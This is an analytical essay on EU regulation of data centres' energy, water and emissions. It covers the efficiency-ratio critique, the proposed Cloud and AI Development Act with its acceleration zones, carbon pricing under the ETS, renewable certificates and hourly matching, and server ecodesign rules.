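Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who work on technology law and ethics in Potsdam and Oxford, argue in four steps that the ratios encourage the growth that causes the damage. They call this the "efficiency paradox".

1. Operators make their computing more efficient, for example by running several virtual machines on one server or by processing many AI requests in one batch. Each further improvement of this kind saves less than the one before.
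2. Because PUE and WUE are ratios to IT energy, savings in the computing do not improve them. To get better scores, an operator has to improve the cooling.
3. Meanwhile, demand for AI keeps growing. Operators install denser racks that produce more heat, and need ever more advanced cooling just to keep their scores where they are.
4. The operators who can afford this are building very large sites. They report excellent ratios while their total use of electricity and water rises, and regulators take the ratios as evidence of progress.

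The second step and part of the fourth follow from the formula for PUE. An operator can expand without limit while its PUE stays constant, and it can save energy in ways that worsen its PUE. This holds however AI or chips change, and it shows that a data centre with a good grade can still use a lot of energy.

The stronger claim, that good scores require larger facilities, does not follow from the formula. The operator in the first example cut its PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 without adding servers. However, growth often improves the score for a simpler arithmetical reason than the one in the paper. A site with a fixed overhead of 20 GWh, plus another 16 GWh for every 100 GWh of computing, has a PUE of 1.36 at 100 GWh of IT use. At 200 GWh its PUE is 1.26, and its grade improves from D to C although the site uses almost twice as much electricity. The label therefore gives operators a small reward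 for growth, which is not necessarily bad, since filling an existing data centre is usually better than building a second one.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Returns on better cooling diminish because PUE can't go below 1.0. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 saves 25% of a site's electricity, from 1.2 to 1.1 saves 8%, and from 1.1 to 1.05 saves less than 5%. Onitiu and colleagues cite a French study that found PUE levelling off since 2023, and another that forecasts only marginal gains. Although there is less and less room to improve PUE, data centres may still be able to become more efficient in other ways.

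For computing itself, the claim looks weak at present. Some of the sources cited for it date from 2020 and 2021, before the AI boom. Energy use per AI task has since fallen steeply, according to the IEA and Google. Individual techniques, such as batching, do reach their limits, but developers have so far found others. The paper gives no date for when it expects the gains to run out, and says that finding one would need a separate analysis. In any case, PUE does not measure the efficiency of computing, so the case against it would be just as strong if chips kept improving for decades.

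The paper's claims about who bears the burden of data centres are better supported. Developers in West London have had to delay whole housing projects until 2035 because data centres need the grid capacity. The paper also mentions Aragón in Spain, where operators have been building 24 large data centres while the regional government pays grants to farmers hit by drought. The grants show how scarce water already is there, but they are not evidence of damage by the data centres, because the drought would have happened anyway.

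### Rebound effects

The paper also relies on work by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, who argued in 2025 that better hardware and cheaper inference may lead people to use more AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI's growth comes from this rebound effect.

The size of the rebound effect probably depends on what becomes more efficient. Better cooling that lowers a site's PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 cuts its electricity bill by almost 8%. If electricity makes up 15% of the cost of AI computing (an assumption, but chips cost far more), the service becomes about 1.2% cheaper. Customers would have to respond to this barely noticeable price cut by using over 8% more AI to cancel the electricity saving. That is very unlikely, so the rebound effect is a poor argument against cooling standards.

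When better chips and software cut the energy and cost of a task by nine tenths, companies can offer services that were far too expensive before, such as agents that work for hours. This extra use, or rebound, could cancel the whole energy saving. The EU's ratios don't cover chip or software efficiency, so the label leaves out the part of the system most likely to produce a rebound.

### Three proposals for better rules

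Onitiu and colleagues want to keep the ratios and add the missing context. They first propose a further delegated regulation that would make operators explain the trade-off between PUE and WUE at each site. Operators would have to disclose upgrades and changes in IT load, and explain why they didn't choose cooling that uses less water. As things stand, the Commission will write one general explanation to accompany all the labels, so it can't mention the circumstances of any particular site. The proposal would fill that gap, but written explanations are hard to compare, and operators can easily make them sound reasonable. Officials would also have to read more than a thousand a year if every large site complied.

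The second proposal would keep thresholds in the minimum standards to remove the worst sites from the market, but the standards would also take account of water stress, meaning how scarce water is where the operator takes it. Operators would report their water use by source and season. This is probably the most useful of the three ideas, because a single limit of 0.4 is too strict for a site beside a large northern lake and may be too generous for one in Aragón in August. The proposal would also reduce a problem with the underlying technical standard, which lets operators include or exclude some sources when they calculate WUE.

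Under the third proposal, the Commission would track the ratios of very large data centres over time, give outside researchers access to the data, and watch for diminishing returns and rebounds. It could do this as part of the review that the adopted act requires. Tracking ratios alone would repeat the mistake that the paper criticises, because neither diminishing returns nor rebounds are visible without the totals. Researchers would need each site's yearly electricity and water use, and ideally some measure of how much computing it did. The Commission already has the electricity and water figures but must keep them confidential.

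## Plans to triple data centre capacity

Better efficiency ratios won't reduce total consumption if the sector grows fast enough, and the Commission wants it to grow fast. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal of 3 June numbered COM(2026) 502, would speed up construction, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years and meeting the EU's needs by 2035. Tripling in that time means growing by 17% to 25% every year. Capacity would rise from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to about 36, and if the sites ran as full as today's, they would use around 210 terawatt-hours a year, or 7.5% of the electricity the EU now generates. (The law firm Arthur Cox dates the tripling to 2030, but five to seven years from the proposal is 2031 to 2033.)

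### Which parts would bind

Under Article 10, every country where companies are building data centres "shall designate at least one data centre acceleration zone" within six months of the law's entry into force. Article 13 would require national authorities to do much of the permitting in advance by issuing an "aggregated baseline permit" for the whole zone. A developer would then apply only for what the baseline permit leaves out, and the procedure could take at most 12 months from a "comprehensive application". For data centres outside the zones, Arthur Cox gives a target of less than 18 months by 2030.

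| Article | What it provides | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 10(1) | Governments designate a zone | Binding where companies are building capacity |
| 10(1) | Governments "consider" grid capacity, waste heat, previously developed land and environmental impact when choosing the zone | They must consider these points but may decide against them |
| 10(2) | Governments analyse the zone's energy needs and the effect on emissions, and review this every three years | Binding "where appropriate"; no limit follows from the result |
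| 11(1) | Governments use EU indicators in their sustainability requirements | Binds only those that set requirements |
| 11(2) | Governments prevent speculative reservation of land and power | Binding |
| 13 | Governments issue the baseline permit and keep to the 12 months | Binding |
| 14 | The Commission designates "strategic projects" | Optional |
| 15 | The Commission monitors computing capacity, demand and the gap between them | Binding, but does not cover energy, water or emissions |

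The main sustainability condition, in Article 11, is weak. The article begins "When setting sustainability requirements" and requires governments to use the indicators that operators already report under the Energy Efficiency Directive, so a government that sets no requirements complies. A stricter government could cap total electricity or water use, since both are among the indicators. But the article refers only to points (a) to (n) of the list, which in the 2024 version seem to stop just before the entries on renewable energy. If this is deliberate, governments may find it hard to require clean power in a zone. It may instead be a drafting slip, which Parliament or the Council could easily correct.

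The Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum that the Energy Efficiency Directive gives operators no incentive to improve "beyond transparency and reputational considerations". It presents the new proposal as the missing incentive and the rating scheme as the way to identify sustainable data centres. Yet Articles 10 to 15 do not mention the label's grades. A developer gets the faster permit for building in the right place, so a data centre likely to be rated G would also qualify, unless the national government had excluded such sites.

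Under Article 14, the Commission may reward a project's performance with strategic status, which can bring EU funding and national support. To qualify, a project must meet two of five criteria: having "highly sustainable or innovative features", contributing to the electricity grid, serving the public sector, using European chips and relieving a local shortage of computing. A project that serves hospitals and runs on European processors would qualify even if it had no environmental merit.

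### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament and the Council decide on the act as equals, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. A European Parliament Research briefing updated on 18 November, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), lists the act as legislation in progress. Neither institution seems to have settled its position by early December. Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, is chairing the talks among governments.

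Most of the public argument has been about who controls Europe's cloud services. Members of Parliament want the act to strengthen European control over essential technologies and help EU industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Among the first reactions Euronews (2026) collected in June, the Finnish member Aura Salla wanted more centralised testing of dependence on foreign technology, and the German software company Nextcloud wanted the rules to cover private firms too. The environmental conditions have received less attention, although Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, asks for sustainability to carry greater weight, "based on achievable criteria".

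### How permits work now

A data centre developer usually needs planning permission, a grid connection and, depending on the design, permits for taking water and running backup generators. National and local authorities grant these under national law, but EU law determines when they must examine the environmental effects before deciding.

The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive has two lists of projects. Projects on the first, such as large power stations and motorways, always need an assessment. National authorities decide whether projects on the second need one, either case by case or by setting thresholds. Neither list names data centres. They usually fall under broader categories on the second list, such as industrial estates or urban development, so a data centre that needs an assessment in one country may not need one in another.

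A data centre's own power supply can also trigger an assessment. The first list includes thermal power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a site with 120 megawatts of backup power would reach that threshold if the authority treated the generators as a power station.

Where an assessment is necessary, the developer writes a report on the project's likely effects on climate, air, water and wildlife, and on the alternatives it considered. The public can comment, and the authority must take the results into account, but it may still approve a harmful project if it gives its reasons. Other laws set firmer limits. Under the Water Framework Directive, for example, authorities must refuse a project that would worsen the official status of a river or aquifer, unless the project qualifies for an exemption.

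Each developer applies for one project, so the system judges one site at a time. If ten companies each plan a data centre that would use 2% of a region's electricity, each can truthfully report a modest effect. The directive does require them to consider cumulative effects with existing and approved projects, so the tenth applicant should mention the nine before it. But the first need not account for later projects, and no authority has to decide whether the combined 20% is acceptable. Another directive requires assessments of plans and programmes, which can deal with such totals, but it applies only where an authority draws up a plan.

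### What the proposal would change

Acceleration zones would move part of the assessment from the site to the zone. Before issuing the baseline permit, the authorities would have to carry out "any relevant environmental assessments" for the zone, and under Article 10 they would combine the assessments of the underlying land-use plans. This could be an improvement, because an official who assesses a zone for ten data centres has to consider all ten and can still choose another location.

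The disadvantage is that authorities would have to assess buildings that nobody has designed yet. They may not know whether operators will cool by evaporating water or with outside air, how many generators there will be, or how dense the racks will be. The baseline permit would leave out "installation-specific permits", so authorities could still assess these details later, but the proposal doesn't define that phrase. If governments read it narrowly, authorities might not assess the most important cooling choices at either stage.

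Every data centre in a zone would also count as strategic under the Commission's 2025 proposal for a regulation on faster environmental assessments (COM(2025) 984). Parliament and the Council are negotiating that proposal separately, so how thoroughly authorities examine an individual site will depend partly on the outcome.

The Commission justifies this status by pointing to data centres' contribution to energy efficiency, clean energy and smarter grids. Some data centres do some work that contributes to these goals, but no operator has to demonstrate this, so a site that only generates advertising videos would have the same status.

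Local residents would have less to object to once a baseline permit existed. Each country would set up an information point to guide developers through the procedure. It could also inform the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance of the data centre project". In a note on an article by Salvatore d'Ambrosio, AI Policy Bulletin (2026) warns that this could backfire. Between January and March 2026, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in total. D'Ambrosio wants Parliament and the Council to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. This seems sensible even if speed is the only goal, because a lawsuit can easily take longer than the months a faster permit saves.

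### Electricity in Ireland, water in Aragón

The 12-month limit would not shorten the wait for a grid connection, which is what delays many projects most. In the recitals, the Commission excludes grid connection permits from the baseline permit. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that developers in Europe's established hubs waited seven to ten years for a connection, so getting planning permission a year sooner would make little difference to them. The proposal does try to shorten this wait indirectly, by having governments estimate each zone's future demand and grid companies take "due account" of the estimate.

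Ireland faced this problem earlier than most of Europe. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. For several years the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect accepted no new data centres around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions for accepting them again. Large new data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover at least 80% of their yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity from Ireland.

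These conditions are much tougher than anything in the Commission's proposal, and they show that a country can attach binding terms to growth. On-site generation protects other customers from power cuts, but much of it will probably burn gas and add to emissions. It is also unclear how Ireland's 80% rule would fit with Article 11. If a condition for a grid connection counts as a "sustainability requirement", Ireland might have trouble applying the rule in an acceleration zone, because the permitted indicators seem to omit renewable energy. Parliament and the Council could settle this by stating that the indicators are a minimum and that governments may go further.

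In Aragón, in north-eastern Spain, the main conflict is over water. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that three data centres planned by Amazon had licences to use about 756,000 cubic metres a year, enough to irrigate 233 hectares of maize. The region irrigates roughly 400,000 hectares, so farming will remain by far the larger user, but a village that shares its supply with a data centre could still face shortages in a dry August. The Guardian also reported that the new sites would use more electricity than all of Aragón does now, a much larger proportional increase than for water.

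The proposal deals with water only in passing. Article 10 lists the points governments must consider when choosing a zone, which include the phasing out of old copper telephone networks but not water supply. Water is covered by a general reference to environmental impacts, and by a requirement that the combined assessment of land-use plans address affected water bodies "where applicable". A government could put a zone in a dry region if it had first considered the environmental impacts and complied with existing water law.

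### The case for building in Europe

The Commission's main argument is that without enough capacity at home, European companies have to send important work to foreign providers, and investors go where computing is cheaper and more plentiful. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. EUDCA, the data centre industry's association, supports the zones for similar reasons.

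The environmental version of this argument is that Europeans will use AI whether or not the EU has the data centres, so it is better to build them under EU rules. This has some force, because generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity in the EU emits a little over half as much carbon dioxide as in the United States, and European operators have to report their consumption. Stopping construction in Frankfurt would reduce the load on the city's grid but might move the emissions to Virginia.

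But the argument assumes that the total amount of computing is fixed and only its location changes. If faster permits and public money make computing cheaper, companies will use more of it, and some of the European capacity will add to foreign capacity instead of replacing it. Nobody seems to have estimated how much would be added and how much replaced. The EU's rules are also a reason to build in Europe only if they require more of operators than disclosure.

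More capacity would not necessarily reduce dependence on American companies either. Articles 10 to 13 set no conditions on who owns a data centre in a zone, although other parts of the act favour European suppliers in public procurement. Connect Europe fears that a few large companies will crowd smaller ones out of the zones, and that projects elsewhere will fall behind in a "two-speed" system. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, agrees with the Commission that Europe is too dependent on American companies, but argues that the law is moving in a direction that would benefit them.

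### Can data centres help the grid?

The Commission also hopes that data centres can help the electricity system. When power is scarce, an operator can postpone training a model for a few hours, run the site on batteries or move work to another region. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the United States could connect 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at times when power is scarce. That is equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in local power lines, which are the main difficulty around Dublin and Amsterdam, and Europe's grids differ from America's. Still, it suggests that modest flexibility could allow grids to serve much more demand.

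The Strategic Roadmap, which the Commission published with the proposal, relies on voluntary agreements to achieve this. In it, the Commission acknowledges that AI and data centres are driving up energy demand, which could affect decarbonisation, prices and other customers' access to the grid. The Commission also expects flexible consumers to reduce peaks in demand and the need for fossil-fuelled power, but that passage is about devices, buildings and industry in general.

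Each planned agreement would be between a data centre operator, the energy companies involved and a public authority. The agreements would cover the grid connection, clean energy, flexibility and energy performance, according to Conventus Law. The European Commission (2026) announced in June that fourteen industry associations had signed a declaration of intent and six companies a declaration of support. Enlit World reported that the Commission intended to publish a model agreement in the second half of 2026. The draft that leaked to Euronews in late November would not require operators to make new green commitments.

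A voluntary agreement can still be useful, since an operator that promises to reduce demand at peak times may get its grid connection years earlier, which is a stronger motive than a good reputation. However, this incentive works only where the grid is congested, and an authority competing with other regions for an investment may not ask for much. If reducing demand for 22 hours a year is enough, the burden is so small that it would be reasonable to require it of any operator building in a zone.

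### Emissions savings elsewhere

The Roadmap's best-known figures measure financial savings. Digital energy tools could save consumers €71 billion, and AI could save up to €94 billion a year by 2035 through better operation and maintenance, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU roadmap says digital energy tools could cut consumer costs*. These figures do not show whether AI will cut more emissions in the rest of the economy than it causes, which is the most ambitious environmental claim made for it. A power company that uses AI to run a gas plant more cheaply may then run it more often, which could increase emissions.

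For emissions, the estimates are global:

| Estimate | Yearly savings in 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ | Companies and households widely adopt AI applications that already exist |
| Stern, Romani and colleagues, *Green and intelligent* (2025) | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | AI speeds up low-carbon change in electricity, food and cars |

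Even the lower figure is four times the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. On these numbers, AI would reduce emissions overall if just over a quarter of the savings materialised. This is a serious argument that critics who count only data centres' consumption leave out.

Both estimates, though, are scenarios of what could happen under favourable conditions. The IEA warned that nothing yet ensures adoption on the scale it assumed. Much of the higher estimate depends on people replacing meat and dairy products with alternatives. AI may help to develop these, but it can't ensure that people eat them. Neither study fully accounts for uses of AI that raise emissions, such as finding oil or making car travel cheaper.

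These global estimates also cover AI as a whole, so they can't show how much of the saving depends on extra data centre capacity. The savings come largely from specialised uses, such as forecasting wind power or controlling a factory's heating. Many of these need far less computing than chatbots and video generators do, and existing data centres could run them. To justify tripling capacity on climate grounds, the Commission would have to show how much further saving the added capacity would make possible.

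### Growth without a ceiling

In early November 2026, thousands of people marched in Dublin to demand a moratorium on new large data centres, and Wade reports that thousands more joined protests in cities from Helsinki to Zaragoza. They mainly object that the EU has a target for data centre growth but none for the resources this growth may use. The proposal's text supports this objection. The Commission would monitor whether the EU has enough computing capacity, but Article 15 does not require it to check whether there is enough electricity and water. Governments would have to estimate each zone's emissions but could approve the zone whatever the result. Supporters argue that savings from AI should be weighed against these concerns, but no permit would depend on those savings.

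The usual argument against a ceiling on data centres is that the EU already caps emissions from power stations, so if data centres use more electricity, others have to emit less. This is a good argument on carbon, to the extent that the cap holds, but the cap doesn't relieve a congested grid in Dublin or a low river in Aragón. An EU-wide moratorium would be a poor remedy for those problems too, because it would restrict data centres in northern Sweden, which has plenty of water and clean power, as much as those on the outskirts of Dublin.

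Limits would work better for individual zones than for the EU as a whole. Article 10 already requires governments to work out how much energy a zone needs and what infrastructure can supply it. Parliament and the Council could require them to use that analysis to cap the zone's electricity and water use, and to stop issuing permits under the baseline once the zone reached the cap. Developers would still get the speed and certainty the Commission wants to offer, and residents would know in advance how much of their grid capacity and water the data centres could use.

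## Carbon pricing, renewable power and hardware rules

Whether data centres need their own limits depends partly on the Emissions Trading System (ETS), the EU's cap on emissions from power stations, heavy industry, and some shipping and aviation. Covered companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU auctions or gives out a fixed number of allowances each year, which companies can trade, and lowers that number over time. Under the schedule set in 2023, it would issue the last new allowances around 2039.

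Data centres don't have to surrender carbon allowances for the electricity they buy, because the power station has already done so. They bear the cost of those allowances through the price of power. In Europe's wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone, and that is often a gas plant. Data centres therefore pay something for carbon even when their supplier owns only wind farms.

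The carbon price is small compared with the other costs of AI. If an allowance costs €80 and a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the carbon price adds €32 to each megawatt-hour, or about a quarter of a power price of €120. If electricity makes up 15% of the cost of AI computing, as in the earlier example on rebound, the carbon price accounts for about 4% of that cost. Doubling the carbon price would make AI computing about 4% more expensive, which few customers would notice.

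### The case for relying on the cap

Economists who think AI-specific limits are unnecessary don't need the carbon price to discourage AI. Their argument is about the total:

1. The number of allowances fixes how much all the companies in the system can emit together.
2. A new data centre makes a gas plant run more, so the plant's owner needs more allowances.
3. No extra allowances exist, so the price rises until some other company finds it cheaper to cut its emissions than to pay.
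4. Total emissions stay the same, and the cuts happen wherever they cost least.

The IEA expects EU data centres to use 45 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. If gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit an extra 18 million tonnes of CO2 a year, just under 2% of the roughly one billion tonnes that the EU's emissions trading system covers. Cement works, steelmakers and other power companies would have to cut their emissions by the same amount to keep the total under the cap. On this view, a separate limit on AI would not reduce total emissions, because it would free allowances for others to use, and it would stop some computing that people value more than its carbon cost.

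This argument is strong, and many environmental critics of AI ignore it. It also applies to the remedies they propose. If a data centre pays for a new wind farm, the gas plants that the wind farm displaces no longer need their allowances, and somebody else can buy them.

### The reserve and the politics of the cap

The total number of allowances that reach the market depends on demand, so it is less fixed than the argument requires. Since 2019 the ETS has had a market stability reserve, which withholds allowances from auction when companies are holding too many unused ones. Under the 2023 reform, the EU cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million.

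| Unused allowances in circulation | What the reserve does | Effect of one extra tonne of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withholds 24% of them a year | Total emissions rise by about a quarter of a tonne in the first year, and by more if the surplus lasts |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withholds everything above 833 million | Total emissions rise by nearly a tonne |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing | None |
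| Below 400 million | Releases 100 million a year | May trigger a release |

In the second row, 18 million tonnes of extra emissions would leave 18 million fewer unused allowances, so the reserve would withhold 18 million fewer and the EU would cancel 18 million fewer. Emissions would therefore rise by close to the full 18 million tonnes. At the end of 2024 the surplus was slightly above this band, at about 1.15 billion allowances. If lawmakers ended the cancellations, all the withheld allowances could eventually return to the market, so the total would be fixed again and the argument for relying on the cap would be stronger. The ETS law required the Commission to review the system in 2026, so the thresholds may well change.

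Once the surplus has gone, extra demand no longer changes the total through the reserve, but it does raise the price, and politicians can change the cap. In 2022 Poland's prime minister proposed freezing the allowance price at €30. A year later the EU brought forward sales of allowances to help pay for its exit from Russian gas. It has also postponed a second trading system, for fuel used in buildings, road vehicles and smaller plants, from 2027 to 2028. None of this was about AI, but if data centres drive up the price while steelworks close, governments will find it harder to keep the cap on its present path. The argument is already weak for technical reasons, and this political pressure may keep it weak in the 2030s.

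EU state aid rules also let governments compensate some industries for the carbon cost in their electricity bills, which can remove the carbon price signal for those industries. In *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy*, a set of recommendations to the German environment ministry, Gupta, Hacker and colleagues (2026) warn against doing this for data centres because it could lock in inefficient infrastructure for decades. Compensation would not change the emissions cap, but other companies would have to make cuts that data centres could have made more cheaply.

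### What the carbon price does not reach

The ETS does not cover emissions from training a model in Texas. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, fertiliser, electricity and a few other goods have had to pay a carbon charge at the EU's border, but the charge does not apply to digital services or chips. A company therefore pays the charge when it imports electricity from a coal plant outside the EU, but not when it imports the output of an AI model that ran on the same electricity.

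On-site gas plants are only a limited gap in EU carbon pricing. The ETS covers any site whose combustion equipment has a total heat input above 20 megawatts. A gas plant generating roughly 10 megawatts of electricity reaches that threshold, so a large data centre with its own gas turbines needs allowances, just as a power company does. Units below 3 megawatts of heat input don't count towards the threshold, so an operator could in principle install forty small engines and stay outside the ETS. The second trading system should cover most of the fuel burned in such engines from 2028. Governments may also exempt backup units that run for no more than 300 hours a year, which includes most diesel generators.

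*Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a policy brief by Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues from the École normale supérieure in Paris, points out that the directive does not address backup diesel either, and does not restrict fossil power for data centres. It cites Ireland, where energy companies met rising demand largely with fossil fuels and data centres, rather than transport or industry, took much of the new capacity. A carbon price makes fossil-fuel plants more expensive, but a data centre that would otherwise wait seven years for a grid connection may be willing to pay it, and the price does not address exhaust fumes near the site.

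Water and materials have no equivalent of the ETS. The nearest thing for water is the Water Framework Directive, which requires governments to control how much anyone takes from rivers and aquifers, normally through permits. Ebert and colleagues suggest using it to cap a data centre's total water consumption and to protect water quality. This needs no new EU law, and a permit can set a maximum in cubic metres. However, a data centre on the public supply usually takes its water under the utility's permit, so the limit would have to be in its contract with the utility or its planning permission.

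### Why 87% renewable does not mean 87% less fossil power

Operators in the first round of EU reporting said renewable energy covered 87% of their consumption. That is nearly twice the 45.3% share of renewables in the EU's electricity, even though most data centres take their power from the same grid as everyone else.

The explanation lies in a certificate called a guarantee of origin. For each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, the producer receives one certificate, which it can sell separately from the power. A data centre buys certificates, cancels them, and may then report that amount of its consumption as renewable. The electricity itself comes from whichever plants are running. According to the European Commission's first technical report on data centres, which had usable figures from 584 sites, the renewable energy broke down as follows:

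| Source of the claim | Share of the renewable energy | Share of all energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of origin | 70.37% | about 61% |
| Power purchase agreements | 29.41% | about 26% |
| Generation on site | 0.22% | about 0.2% |

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract with a particular wind or solar farm. It can help the developer get a loan and build the farm, so the researchers consider these agreements more directly useful than certificates alone. Buying a certificate from a hydroelectric dam built in 1965 changes very little, because the dam would have run anyway. Certificates have often cost around a euro per megawatt-hour or less. At one euro, a site using 100 gigawatt-hours a year could claim to use only renewable power for €100,000, about 1% of its electricity bill.

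If the whole sector claimed 87%, and this led to no new renewable capacity, the renewable share left for all other customers would fall from 45.3% to about 44.2%. The country figures show that the claims only loosely match the physical supply. Reporting sites in Ireland, where gas is the largest source of electricity, averaged 99% renewable, while those in Sweden, which burns almost no fossil fuel for power, averaged 50%. Few Swedish sites took part, and nuclear power does not count as renewable, but the figures would still mislead a reader looking for the data centres with the cleanest electricity.

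### Annual and hourly matching

The present rules compare a data centre's annual electricity use with its annual renewable supply. For example, a data centre might use 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day, and have a contract with a solar farm that produces 240 a day, all within eight hours. By daily or annual totals, the site is 100% renewable. But solar power covers the site's use only during those eight hours, which is 80 of the 240 megawatt-hours, or a third. For the other sixteen hours, the site depends on the grid, where the electricity may come from gas.

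Other customers use the surplus solar power at midday, when it may displace gas. In a country with little solar power, annual matching can save almost as much carbon as hourly matching. The saving from annual matching shrinks as more solar farms are built, because they all produce at the same time. Hourly matching gives operators a reason to buy wind as well as solar, install batteries, or move flexible work to sunny hours. It is also more expensive, particularly for the last few per cent, which have to cover windless nights.

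The matching rule also affects reported emissions, which companies calculate in two ways. Location-based accounting multiplies consumption by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting counts contracts and certificates, then applies the carbon intensity of the "residual mix" to the remaining consumption. The residual mix is the grid power left after others have claimed the renewable part. Suppose a site uses 100 gigawatt-hours on a grid that averages 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, with a residual mix of 450 grams, and holds certificates for 87 gigawatt-hours, only 40 of which match its use hour by hour.

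| Method | Calculation | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100 GWh × 300 g | 30,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, annual matching | 13 GWh × 450 g | 5,850 tonnes |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 60 GWh × 450 g | 27,000 tonnes |

The location-based figure is better for comparing the physical supply, but it gives an operator no credit for financing a wind farm. The annual market-based figure gives full credit, even for certificates that financed nothing. Publishing both would let readers see how far they differ. Neither measures which power station produces more because of the data centre, which matters most when a government decides whether to permit the data centre.

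### The stricter rule that the Commission dropped

The Commission nearly changed this. According to Arthur Cox, the March 2026 draft of the rating scheme would have counted a guarantee of origin only if the power came from a plant that was no more than ten years old and in the same bidding zone (an area with a single wholesale price) as the data centre, and was generated in the same 15-minute period in which the data centre used it.

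Eurelectric's *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) set out the power industry's objections in July. Eurelectric represents electricity producers and sellers of guarantees of origin, so its members would lose some of the market for certificates from old dams. It argued that:

- older plants produce power with the same climate benefit as new ones
- guarantees exist to track consumption independently of real-time flows
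- narrow zones and time periods would leave too few certificates to trade
- data centres would face rules that other industries do not, and might go elsewhere.

The point about older plants is correct but does not address the concern behind the age limit, which is whether a purchase causes anyone to generate more clean power. The point about trading is stronger, because few countries issue hourly certificates yet, and a rule that nobody can comply with produces no information. On equal treatment, the EU already has similar rules for hydrogen production, another large new user of electricity. Under a 2023 regulation, companies that want to call their hydrogen renewable generally need power from recently built plants in the same zone, matched monthly at first and hourly from 2030. The hydrogen industry blames these rules for slow investment, so the precedent also supports Eurelectric's warning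 about cost.

In June, *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate argument about nuclear power had delayed the label, while the energy commissioner was telling companies to support clean power and reuse their heat. By July, a new draft allowed the calculations to include nuclear and geothermal energy, according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*. Including nuclear makes sense if the purpose is to cut carbon, and it would make hourly matching easier because reactors run at night, but the resulting measure should then not be called "renewable".

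Mereu reports that the act the Commission adopted in September accepts annual certificates without hourly or seasonal matching. This affects only the information printed beside the A-to-G grades. It would matter much more in the minimum standards, for which the Commission's consultants have suggested 100% renewable energy by 2030. If annual certificates were enough, Europe's data centres, using 70 terawatt-hours a year, could go from 87% to 100% renewable by buying about nine million more certificates, which would cost the whole sector about €9 million a year at €1 each.

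The industry's own pledge has the same weakness. Signatories of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact promised that by the end of 2030 they would match all their electricity consumption with either renewable energy or hourly carbon-free energy, so an operator can choose whichever is cheaper.

### Servers, waste and raw materials

The EU has had ecodesign rules for servers since 2020, under Regulation 2019/424. They cover products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is. Power supplies must meet a minimum efficiency, and ordinary servers must stay within a limit on idle power and do a minimum amount of work per watt. The rules on materials require that technicians can remove parts such as memory and processors without destroying them, that owners can erase data securely so they can resell equipment, and that manufacturers keep firmware (the built-in software) available for years.

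AI servers, which may use ten times as much power as office servers, fall under only some of these rules. The rules on power supplies and materials generally apply to them. The limits on idle power and efficiency apply to office servers but not to "high performance computing" servers, which the regulation defines to include machines designed for deep learning, or to servers with built-in accelerators (GPUs and other specialised AI chips). The regulation sets no efficiency limit for accelerators sold separately either, because they are components and not servers.

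The exemption was made because the standard test measures general-purpose computing and would be a poor measure of a machine built for AI. A limit on idle power is also less useful for hardware so expensive that its owner tries never to leave it idle. But the exemption dates from 2019, when such servers were a small part of the market. The Commission has been reviewing the regulation for years, and as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have adopted a revised version. The newer Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, in force since 2024, would let the Commission go further and set requirements on recycled content, durability or the carbon footprint of manufacture, but there are no such rules for servers yet.

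How long a server should be kept depends on how clean the grid is. Suppose an AI server uses 70 megawatt-hours a year, and a new model that does the same work with half the electricity causes 5 tonnes of emissions to make. On a grid that emits 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, replacing the old server saves 21 tonnes a year, which offsets the manufacturing emissions in about three months. At 50 grams, it saves 1.75 tonnes a year, and the offset takes almost three years. As European electricity gets cleaner, manufacturing will make up more of the footprint, and early replacement will be harder to justify on climate grounds. The ETS will not cover most of these manufacturing emissions, because they arise in Asia.

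Data centre reporting won't reveal any of this. Lenoir and colleagues rank the omission of embodied emissions among the directive's most serious limitations, and note that operators don't have to report what happens to discarded servers. The law on electronic waste applies to servers and makes producers pay for collection and treatment. Its recycling targets are based on weight, so a recycler can do well on them by recovering the steel case and the copper while losing the few grams of rarer metals on the circuit boards.

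The Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since 2024, sets supply goals for 2030. By then the EU should be able to mine 10% of the strategic materials it uses each year, process 40% and recycle 25%, and depend on no single outside country for more than 65% of any of them. These goals could increase recycling, but they also encourage new mines, and none limits how much material a data centre's hardware may contain. Another law requires importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to check whether the trade finances armed conflict, but it applies to ores and metals, not to finished servers that contain them.

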